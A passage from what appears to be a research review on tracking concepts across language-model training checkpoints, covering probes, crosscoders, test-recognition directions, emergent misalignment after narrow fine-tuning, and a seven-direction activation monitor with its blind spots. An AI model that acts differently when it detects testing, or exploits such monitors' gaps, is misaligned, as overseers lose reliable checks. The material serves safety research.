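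The exponent λ is defined by the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ.

| Loss near the minimum | Volume of good settings | λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w² | Proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | Proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |
| Does not depend on w | Constant | 0 |
| u² + v² | Proportional to ε | 1 |
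| (u + v)² | Proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

The model in the last row has two weights, but the loss depends only on their sum, so λ is the same as for a single weight. A higher λ means a more complex model, as it did for Elliott and colleagues' cheese-seeking agent.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a language model. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ by repeatedly nudging the weights at random, with one pull towards low loss and another towards the checkpoint. They then calculated

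estimated λ = nβ × (average loss of the nudged models − loss of the checkpoint)

where n is the number of examples and β sets how strongly the method favours low loss. For a single weight with loss w², and ignoring the pull towards the checkpoint, the average loss of the nudged models is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, as it should.

They calculated this at checkpoints throughout training and placed a boundary between stages wherever the curve briefly levelled off. This gave five stages for their small language model.

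| Steps | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows which |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common phrases and began to use word position; the future induction heads began to interact |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token formed |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and in-context learning appeared |
| After 17,000 | Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change |

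The estimate fell during the third stage, so the model became simpler by this measure while a new mechanism was forming. Existing theories of staged learning mostly predict increases.

The behaviour of a second model, with about 50,000 weights, is closer to a safety problem. The model learned to continue a series of numerical examples. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. The estimated λ fell over the same period, and many of the weights in the model's final normalisation layer went to zero. Someone who tested only typical inputs would have missed the decline, but the change in λ would have been a reason to test unusually large inputs too.

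λ is useful for monitoring because it can be estimated without labels or a known mechanism. But most of the stages coincided with changes in behaviour, so λ did not generally give advance warning. It also does not identify what has changed, and Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce separate stages. They found the stage boundaries after training, by smoothing the curve from the whole run. The theory behind the method is also weaker for this use, because it is exact for Bayesian learning, an idealised method that weighs all possible weight settings, but does not directly cover gradient descent (*Math for AI safety*, 2026).

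*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a further difficulty with larger models. In Pythia's 1-billion-weight model, the usual settings shift each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the checkpoint. Ji and colleagues restricted the shifts to a region where the predictions stay the same, and measured all 144 attention heads and other components at all 154 checkpoints.

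They compared these measurements with a mechanism the model uses to match closing brackets to opening ones, which they had identified separately through interventions. When a component became more important for the task, a simple measure of how sensitive the predictions were to its weights tended to rise too, with a typical correlation of 0.51 between the two changes. Much of this correlation came from a trend that the whole model shared, so the measure is better at detecting a change than at locating it. Two related measures were more specific to individual components, but one of them did not track the growth of a component that was already part of the mechanism.

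### Whether the abruptness comes from the test

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many sudden gains in ability are artefacts of how researchers score them. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although the model's accuracy on each token has improved at a constant rate.

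This objection doesn't explain the three cases above. Chen and colleagues still found both transitions clear when they repeated their measurements with continuous scores, using the amount of attention on the correct word and the relative probability of the correct sentence. The transitions also remained when they plotted them against how far the weights had moved instead of against training steps, so a burst of large weight changes was not responsible. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as a difference between two losses, which has no threshold, and Zucchet and colleagues' plateau is in the loss itself.

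The objection does matter for lead times. If researchers compare a continuous internal measure with a pass-or-fail test, the internal measure will often seem to change first simply because the test doesn't measure partial progress. In the ten-token example, a probe might detect the improvement at p = 0.6, when the pass rate is still near zero, but the model's token probabilities would show it too. A fair comparison therefore also needs a continuous measure of behaviour.

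Smooth progress on one ability can also produce a sudden gain in another. Chen and colleagues describe a chess test in which language models could find a checkmate in one move only if they were large, but their ability to suggest legal moves improved steadily with size. Testers could have followed this steady improvement from the models' behaviour, without examining their activations.

### How well the timing repeats

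If a transition comes at the same point each time developers repeat a training run, they can study one run closely and know when to watch for it in the next. The timing seems fairly consistent when the training recipe stays the same. Chen and colleagues' three runs developed grammatical attention at about the same step, though its stability afterwards varied. Five BERT runs from another group showed a similar pattern on a slightly faster schedule, but had too few checkpoints to date the change exactly. Zucchet and colleagues saw so little variation among five seeds that they used only one for most later experiments. Hoogland and colleagues also found similar stages with different seeds.

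These are small samples, and they concern skills that nearly every run acquires. Biderman and colleagues cite work showing that when a model is barely able to learn an ability, runs that differ only in their seed can fall into separate clusters that behave differently on new inputs and use different internal mechanisms. The seed could therefore affect whether a rare distinction, such as tested versus deployed, forms at all, as well as when it forms.

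The timing also changes with the architecture and training data, sometimes in ways that researchers have predicted. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis implied that smeared keys would bring in-context learning to one-layer models. Zucchet and colleagues predicted that a model would build its recall mechanism sooner if some people appeared in the data much more often than others. In their tests, this imbalance shortened the plateau unless it was extreme.

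Both are predictions about the effect of changing the architecture or the data. A warning system would have the harder task of using a measurement taken partway through a run to forecast a change in behaviour that has not yet begun. Biderman and colleagues write that researchers rarely predict a model's behaviour before training it, apart from its loss and some benchmark scores. They do report one encouraging result, that partly trained checkpoints of a model were better than fully trained smaller models at predicting how much training text the model would memorise by the end of training.

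## Following individual concepts across language model checkpoints

A probe that works at one checkpoint can fail at a later one even though the model still encodes the concept, because training can move the concept to a different direction in activation space. Suppose a model encodes plural nouns along the direction (1, 0) at step 512 and along (0, 1) at step 2,000. The activation for "keys" changes from (3, 0) to (0, 3), so the output of a probe that reads only the first number drops from 3 to 0. A researcher who relied on this probe would conclude that the model had forgotten plurals. The correspondence problem is working out which directions at different checkpoints encode the same concept.

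In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) fitted a sparse autoencoder with 512 features to the final checkpoint of the 12-billion-weight Pythia model, then applied it to 24 earlier checkpoints. Fewer than 3% of the autoencoder's concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps, and over 99% were active at the end. The share fell by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. The model seems unlikely to have lost and relearned that many concepts so quickly. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the features may have been reorganised, or that training temporarily became less effective. Their method can't distinguish a concept that has disappeared from one that has moved, so the low early figure is also hard to interpret.

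A researcher can follow a labelled concept by fitting a new probe at every checkpoint. Unlabelled features are harder to follow. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint learn partly different features, in an arbitrary order, so matching features across checkpoints is error-prone.

### One list of features for every checkpoint

A crosscoder avoids the matching step by processing a token's activations from all the checkpoints together. Let a_t(x) be the activation for token x at checkpoint t.

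1. The encoder combines the activations from all checkpoints into one list of feature strengths:

 f(x) = σ(Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b)

 Each checkpoint has its own matrix E_t, b is a constant list, and σ sets weak values to zero.

2. The decoder rebuilds each checkpoint's activation from that shared list:

 â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + c_t

 Column i of D_t, written d_i,t, is the direction of feature i at checkpoint t, and c_t is another constant list.

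3. Fitting the crosscoder minimises

 loss = Σ_t ‖a_t(x) − â_t(x)‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_i Ω(f_i(x) ‖d_i,t‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active features, with Ω chosen so that the crosscoder uses few of them for each token.

At checkpoint t, feature i adds f_i(x) d_i,t to the rebuilt activation. Its strength f_i(x) is the same at every checkpoint, so any change over training must appear in d_i,t. In the plural-noun example, a strength of 3 with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds both activations. The direction turns but its length stays at 1, so the concept moved without weakening.

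If the model didn't have the concept at step 0, any contribution from the feature at that checkpoint would increase both the reconstruction error and the penalty, so fitting shrinks d_i,0 to nearly zero. The length ‖d_i,t‖, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly a feature is present at each checkpoint.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) checked this interpretation in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* by fitting a probe at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probe's error was lower where the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.87.

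The encoder mixes information from all checkpoints, so a feature's strength on a token at step 1,000 partly depends on activations from the end of training. A crosscoder can reconstruct the history of a finished run, but following a run in progress would mean refitting the crosscoder as new checkpoints arrive.

### When features form

Ge and colleagues fitted crosscoders to the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. Some features were already present in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. They grew abruptly or gradually and peaked at widely varying times.

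Before step 1,000, the models mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, which fits Belrose and colleagues' results. The features that formed afterwards tended to last. Most were present in over 60% of all checkpoints, and the most possible was 66%, the share of checkpoints from step 1,000 or later.

The features' directions also changed sharply around step 1,000. Directions before and after this point were nearly at right angles to each other, but the later ones rotated slowly enough to stay noticeably similar to their final versions. The correspondence problem therefore seems worst at the start of training. But Ge and colleagues measured this on features that emerged during training, which have little strength before step 1,000, so part of the apparent turn may come from early directions that never represented much.

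More complex features tended to peak later, but the tendency was weak. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The correlation between this rating and the time of the peak was 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing (0.31² ≈ 0.10).

The order is clearer for particular kinds of feature. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on wider context mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In the smaller model, Ge and colleagues looked for features that help it choose "are" after "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark the phrase between the noun and the verb. Removing a few dozen features disrupted the model's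 performance on such tasks.

The readout, which turns the last activation into next-token scores, changes in the same period. He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to the readout's weights at 32 checkpoints, so each feature is a group of tokens whose scores move together. This method needs the saved weights but no text. In three Pythia models, the readout changed most between steps 512 and 1,600. By step 1,000, they could read all 35 word categories they tested, such as nouns for animals, from the smallest model's readout. OLMo-2's readout changed most at a similar stage, 1–3% of the way through its main training phase, but that peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

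They also combined activations from one checkpoint with the readout from another. In Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model, applying the readout from step 1,000 to the activations from step 256 gave a loss 1.5 nats lower than using the step 256 readout. This also suggests that the readout lags behind the activations early in training, so a behaviour may first appear when the readout changes rather than when the concept forms.

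### Token features and concept features

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, use SAE-Track, a method that needs less computation and can run alongside training. It fits an ordinary sparse autoencoder to the first checkpoint, then fits one to each later checkpoint, starting from the previous autoencoder. Activations change little between nearby checkpoints, so a feature usually keeps its place in the autoencoder's list of features, and each later autoencoder needs less than a twentieth of the fitting that the first one did.

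Most of the results come from a Pythia model with 410 million weights. Features for particular tokens, such as "century", were present from the first checkpoint, while features for concepts formed later. One concept feature, for user authentication, responded to both the word "authentication" and the code "getRole()".

To measure how far a feature had formed, Xu and colleagues took the inputs that activated it most strongly at the end of training. They then calculated

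progress at step t = average similarity among these inputs − average similarity among random inputs

where similarity is the cosine between two activations at step t. For example, if the chosen inputs have an average similarity of 0.5 and random inputs 0.3, progress is 0.2. This measure rose gradually for most concept features. For token features it was high from the start, but that isn't evidence of learning, because even a network with random weights gives similar activations to two copies of the same word.

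Many features kept changing direction after their meaning had settled, so a probe may need refitting even when the concept is stable. The progress measure can be computed only after training, because Xu and colleagues used the final checkpoint to choose the inputs.

### When a feature becomes causally important

A feature can be strong without affecting the behaviour of interest. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, therefore measured how much each feature helped a model to choose the right verb form at different checkpoints. They studied versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM with about 1 billion weights each. For each prompt, they started from

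m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

A feature's effect is the change in m when the feature's strength is set to zero. Suppose the model gives the correct verb a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, so m is ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If both probabilities are 0.5 without the feature, m rises to 0 and the effect is 1.39. A positive effect means the feature was helping the model favor the correct verb.

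Bayazit and colleagues then compared the checkpoints:

relative effect at checkpoint t = |effect at t| / sum of |effect| over all the checkpoints

The table gives this measure for four features in Pythia at three points in training.

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The word piece "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
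| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The measure leaves out the size and sign of effects. Effects of 0.001 and 0.003 give the same relative values as effects of 0.1 and 0.3, so Bayazit and colleagues looked only at the features with the largest effects. A feature that helps at one checkpoint and does harm at another also looks equally important at both. The researchers estimated the effects from gradients, because removing every feature separately would take too long, and they note that such estimates don't guarantee a causal relationship.

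Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 64 to 2,000). It then stayed level, but the features behind it kept changing, from detectors of particular word pieces to detectors of grammatical classes. In OLMo, accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the activations continued to change until training ended at 3 trillion. BLOOM at first had separate features for different languages, and some of these later merged into shared ones. Much of this happened after its accuracy had levelled off.

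In these models, much of the internal change therefore came after the behaviour appeared. A monitor built on the features responsible for the behaviour at 4 billion tokens could be tracking the wrong features by the end of training, even if accuracy stayed the same. The results don't show how long before the original rise in accuracy the internal change began, because Bayazit and colleagues compared only a few checkpoints and chose them where accuracy or activations had visibly changed.

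### How models come to separate true from false

Among goal-relevant concepts, truth has some of the best evidence on when models learn it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that separating true statements from false ones helps a model predict text because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles with labelled events, 2.1% of the events were certainly false, and two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as if falsehoods were spread at random. A model that recognises one falsehood can therefore predict the next one better.

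To test this idea, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens, each made of a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An example would be "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". In a fraction ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. With a very large number of possible attributes, recognising whether the first one is correct lowers the average loss on the second by

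H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

The model gains 0.69 nats from separating true sequences from false ones if half are true, but only 0.056 nats if 99% are true. The separation did appear later when true sequences were more common.

In the simplest version of the model, the separation works as follows:

1. The attention layer adds up what the subject and the attribute contribute. The subject contributes the attribute that the model remembers for it, and the attribute contributes its own negative.
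2. If the two match, they cancel. If they don't, both are left over and make the activation longer.
3. A normalisation step divides the activation by its length, which shrinks everything else in it after a false statement. The scores for the next attribute shrink too, so the model becomes less confident.

Suppose the rest of the activation has length 1. After a true statement, normalisation leaves it at 1. If a false statement leaves an extra part of length 2 at right angles to the rest, the total length is √5, so normalisation shrinks the rest to 1/√5, or about 0.45. A linear probe can distinguish 1 from 0.45. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model no linear probe could separate the two cases without normalisation.

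They then trained all the weights of a one-layer model, with 99% of sequences true. It memorised the correct attributes within 1,000 steps, and at that point predicted a correct attribute almost with certainty even after a false statement. True and false became linearly separable abruptly, after about 7,500 steps. The model's misplaced confidence after false statements fell at about the same time, so tracking the internal grouping would have been little or no help in predicting the change in behaviour that depended on it.

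The model memorised the facts thousands of steps earlier, and the mechanism depends on them. But memorisation would have been a poor predictor of whether a model would separate true from false, because a model trained only on true sequences also memorised the facts and never did so.

Ravfogel and colleagues also had Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model complete factual statements that followed either true or false statements. The table shows how often it gave the correct token, how much higher its uncertainty (measured as entropy) was after false statements, and how well a probe distinguished true preceding statements from false ones.

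| Step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe score (0.5 is chance) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 44% | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The probe's score did not noticeably rise before the extra uncertainty in Pythia either. By step 3,000, the extra uncertainty had reached 42% of its final size, while the probe's score had risen only about a quarter of the way from chance to its final value. These two scales aren't directly comparable, and the early scores below 0.5 suggest that the probe was noisy. A lead of less than 2,000 steps could also have gone unnoticed between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The changes were more gradual than in the small model. Ravfogel and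 colleagues found no evidence that normalisation produces the separation in Pythia.

An intervention on a finished model suggests that the model uses this direction. In Llama 3, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, two false sentences made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely than two true ones did. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones, the correct answer became more likely again. They didn't repeat this at earlier checkpoints, so it is unknown when the model began to use the direction.

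The direction may also represent something other than truth. In the small models, the "true" attribute is the one that usually follows a subject in the training data, so a popular misconception would count as true.

Training seems to create the distinction between true and false statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 with a copy that had random weights. Probes for true statements about animals scored 1.0 on the trained model and 0.50–0.58 on the random copy. The truth direction also seems stable after pretraining. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a truth probe fitted to the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 worked on the fine-tuned versions with little loss of accuracy.

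### Toxicity, privacy and the recognition of tests

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained new probes for every layer at each of 360 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. They tested whether the model separated true statements from false ones, toxic from harmless ones, and stereotyped from neutral ones, along with distinctions related to privacy and robustness. Probe accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated.

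Some of these probes may have detected less than their names suggest. The robustness probe separated ordinary sentences from copies in which 5% of the letters had been switched between upper and lower case. A model can register odd capital letters without any concept of robustness. Qian and colleagues also didn't measure when the corresponding behaviours appeared, so their results can't show whether the internal distinctions came first.

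A truth direction taken from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining still worked in the finished chat model. Adding it to the chat model's activations raised the share of truthful answers on a test about common misconceptions from 39% to 73%, compared with 70% for a direction taken from the chat model itself. Together with the results on Llama 3.1, this suggests that the correspondence problem becomes manageable later in training, at least for truth.

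*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studies whether models distinguish tests from ordinary use. It uses the two sizes of Olmo 3, whose developers released a version from each main stage of training. The stages are, in order, pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (in which the model imitates example answers), training on preferences between answers, and training for reasoning.

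Researchers found a direction for test recognition by comparing activations for 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then used it to separate real conversations from questions in a published honesty test. It already separated the two to some extent in the pretrained models. Separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and then stayed level. The direction also changed during supervised fine-tuning. The cosine similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned versions was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one, while the similarity among the later versions was at least 0.998. A probe for test recognition would therefore need refitting after supervised fine-tuning, but probably not again.

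The models' output changed less. Another language model checked the answers for signs that the model was treating the prompt as a test. In the larger Olmo 3, such signs appeared in 0.9% of answers after pretraining, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the reasoning version. The probe could therefore detect the distinction before the model often expressed it. But the probe couldn't predict which prompts would produce these answers. Across all six models, its correlation with the output stayed below 0.19, and it was mostly no better than a random direction. Pushing activations along the probe's direction did make the models mention tests more often.

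The conversations and the test questions also differ in topic and style, and the probe may partly detect those differences. In some layers, particularly in Olmo 3, the probe did worse than chance, which would be odd if the model cleanly represented being tested. The earliest version in the study is a fully pretrained model, so the study can't show when during pretraining the distinction formed.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed awareness of being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. These figures describe the model's output, so we can't tell from them whether an internal change came first.

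### Faults of learned dictionaries

Crosscoders and sparse autoencoders can find features that look meaningful in a network that hasn't learned anything, such as the features Ge and colleagues found at step 0 and the early token features in SAE-Track. These tools therefore need a baseline at step 0, as probes do.

A concept can also appear more than once in the list of features. Ge and colleagues occasionally saw very active features split into several with similar meanings and directions. If one of these grows as another shrinks, a researcher who follows only the shrinking one will think the concept is disappearing.

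The features an autoencoder finds also depend on the random starting point of the fitting, especially the features that look most important. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted autoencoders several times to each of ten language models. In five of the models, three of them from the Pythia family, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

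They trace this to a few extremely large activation values, which can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction with one feature, or with several whose components in other directions cancel. For example, the vector (1, 0) is also the sum of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). Removing either of these leaves an error of 0.5 in the second number, which was originally 0. This error makes the removed feature look important, although another run would have divided the vector differently.

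Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before fitting and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5%, though only about half to two thirds of all features recurred. Autoencoders with a penalty on the total size of the feature strengths, similar to the one in Bayazit and colleagues' crosscoders, also had mostly reproducible top features. The type of threshold that Ge and colleagues use did not prevent the problem. These tests all used single-checkpoint autoencoders, so how far the results apply to crosscoders is uncertain.

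The dominant direction also inflates the share of variance that a dictionary explains, which is the usual measure of its quality. One autoencoder for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed a third of the variance outside the dominant direction, and a concept could lie entirely within that missing third.

Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing from a dictionary. Ge and colleagues fitted their crosscoders to 800 million tokens of general text, in which a concept that occurs once in a million tokens would appear about 800 times. A dictionary has a limited number of features, and fitting favours those that reduce the total error most, which puts a rare concept at a disadvantage to others that occur thousands of times as often. A dictionary may therefore have no feature for the difference between testing and deployment even if the model represents it. Fitting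 the dictionary to text with many examples of both situations should help, as should using a probe trained on labelled examples.

Training a crosscoder takes more compute with each checkpoint added, so researchers leave most checkpoints out. After step 47,000, Ge and colleagues' checkpoints are nearly 14,000 steps (about 29 billion tokens) apart, so they can only roughly date features that emerge late in training.

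The choice of checkpoints can also change how a feature seems to develop during training. In He and colleagues' main crosscoder for the readout of Pythia's 1-billion-weight model, 24% of the features peaked early and then faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure was 0.02%.

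## Fine-tuning experiments: does the internal change precede the misbehaviour?

Researchers who study pretraining usually depend on the checkpoints a developer chose to save, and few of the changes they find are harmful. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. It lets researchers cause a harmful change on purpose and save a checkpoint every few steps.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

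In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, on programming requests, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Other narrow datasets have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with wrong advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, rewarding a model for wrong answers without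 giving it any to copy.

This suits the question of timing because researchers can produce the effect in a short training run, repeat the run with harmless data as a control, and ask the model the same questions at every checkpoint. Many of the questions are about goals, such as what the model would wish for or what it would do as ruler of the world. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how well it fits human values, and answers below 30 count as misaligned. The misalignment rate is the share of misaligned answers, excluding refusals, stray code and incoherent text.

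### A monitor made of seven directions

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) test the timing most directly, in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it. For harmlessness, one instruction is to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its opposite is to help regardless.

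Nghiem and colleagues combined every instruction with 30 questions and recorded the activation at the last token before the model's answer. The direction for a trait is the average activation under the five positive instructions minus the average under the five negative ones, scaled to length 1. They took all seven directions from the original model and kept them fixed during fine-tuning.

At each checkpoint k, they ran 115 neutral prompts, such as questions about music or neural networks, and averaged the activations to get h_k. They then calculated

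drift along trait t = (h_k − h₀) · d_t / ‖h₀‖

where d_t is the trait's direction and h₀ is the average before fine-tuning. For example, if the harmlessness direction is (1, 0) and the average activation moves from (3, 4) to (2, 4), the drift is −1/5, or −0.2.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven numbers for each checkpoint. They fitted a separate forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion weights (Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2), using runs on insecure code, bad medical advice, compliance with harmful requests, and harmless mathematics problems. An alarm goes off when the estimate exceeds 6%.

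They tested it on three datasets they had kept out of the fitting: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. Each run used 1,000 examples and lasted about 120 steps, with a checkpoint every 10 steps. They trained with LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and learning a small correction to them. Three random seeds per combination gave 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous, meaning their measured misalignment rate was above 6%.

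The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and raised a false alarm at 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). The table compares it with monitors based on other measurements.

| What the monitor uses | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drift along the seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one direction for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
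| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The monitor's miss rate depends on which directions it uses. A monitor using seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 37% of dangerous checkpoints, and one using random directions missed 44%. But the names of the seven traits don't reliably indicate what the monitor detects. It missed only 2.8% when using the honesty direction alone, although the test questions cover much more than honesty. Nghiem and colleagues advise against treating the seven trait directions as separate probes for seven behaviours.

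### When the alarm went off

A monitor can classify checkpoints almost perfectly and still give no advance warning, because flagging a checkpoint where the model already misbehaves counts as a success. Nghiem and colleagues therefore also compared the step when the alarm first went off with the step when the measured misalignment rate first passed 6%. Both events occurred in 24 of the 36 runs.

| First alarm | Runs |
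| --- | --- |
| Before the misalignment rate passed 6% | 4 |
| At the same checkpoint | 16 |
| After it | 4 |

The internal change preceded the misbehaviour by 0.4 steps on average, with a median of 0 and a range from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. The total net lead across all 24 runs was about 10 steps, the distance between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Nghiem and colleagues write in the introduction that the monitor fires "at or before" the behavioural change in 20 of 24 runs. This is accurate, but the monitor fired before the change in only 4 runs. It fired at the same time in 16 and afterwards in 4, so it also fired at or after the change in 20 of 24 runs. Where they discuss timing directly, they call the monitor "primarily concurrent with behavioral onset" and recommend it as a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints to test. The monitor needs only the prompts, while the behavioural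 test also needs the model to write answers and a second model to grade them.

The few early alarms were spread unevenly. On risky financial advice, the average lead was 10 steps for Llama, 3.3 for Qwen and 0 for the other two models. All five false alarms came in runs that later passed 6%, and none in the 12 runs that stayed safe, so they could count as early warnings.

A lead of one checkpoint is within the noise of the behavioural test. Each checkpoint answered 72 questions once. If all the answers are usable, four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6%, which counts as safe, and five give 6.9%, which counts as dangerous. One chance answer can therefore shift the measured start of the misbehaviour by 10 steps or more.

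The monitor's design also makes early warning unlikely. Nghiem and colleagues fitted it to estimate the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so a perfect version would go off exactly when the measured rate passed 6%. Fitting it instead to the rate two or three checkpoints later could show whether activations contain advance warning. The result of 0.4 steps shows that this monitor gives almost no warning, but it doesn't rule out earlier warning from another internal signal.

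Checkpoints every 10 steps may also be too infrequent, especially when training changes all of a model's weights. In those runs, drift along the main direction levelled off within 10 steps, compared with about 60 steps under LoRA. Most of the internal change was over by the first checkpoint after the start, so these runs can't show whether it came before the misbehaviour.

### Harmless training and unfamiliar models

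Any fine-tuning changes activations, so a monitor might detect only that training has taken place. To check this, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of reckless advice about extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each prompt. They fine-tuned the four models on either the reckless or the safe answers, so the runs differed only in what the answers contained.

The misalignment rate reached 7–26% after training on the reckless answers and stayed below 0.5% after training on the safe ones. Safe training still moved the activations a long way. In Llama, they drifted 72% as far as they did after reckless training, but the monitor's estimate of misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all these runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones. It did worse on Qwen, where it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints.

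The control also shows why the monitor needs more than one number to separate runs. Across the main runs, 79% of the variation in drift lies along a single direction, towards less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Two Llama runs ended at nearly the same point along this direction, but one had a misalignment rate of 4% and the other 29%. The monitor could separate them because their other coordinates differed.

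The monitor depends heavily on having seen similar cases. Its performance fell sharply in several tests:

- On a 14-billion-weight version of Qwen, a monitor fitted to the four smaller models missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints. Refitting it to Qwen's own runs reduced the misses to 16%. On Phi-4, another model of the same size, the original monitor missed none.
- On models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, it never went off. After refitting, it flagged every checkpoint at thresholds up to 15%, whether or not the model was dangerous by that standard.
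- When Nghiem and colleagues left out all the harmful advice and the extreme-sports data, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The remaining data contained only three dangerous examples for Llama and none for the other two. It still worked for Mistral, which had 65.

The monitor probably fails on models that start out misaligned because it measures change. The activations of such a model need not move much for it to stay misaligned. This is a serious gap for a developer who receives a model from elsewhere, or who fine-tunes one in several stages and misses a problem in the first. The last test shows that the monitor has to be trained on examples of the misbehaviour from the same model it will monitor. Like the progress measures for modular addition, it relies on somebody having already seen the outcome.

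### Persona features and doses of bad data

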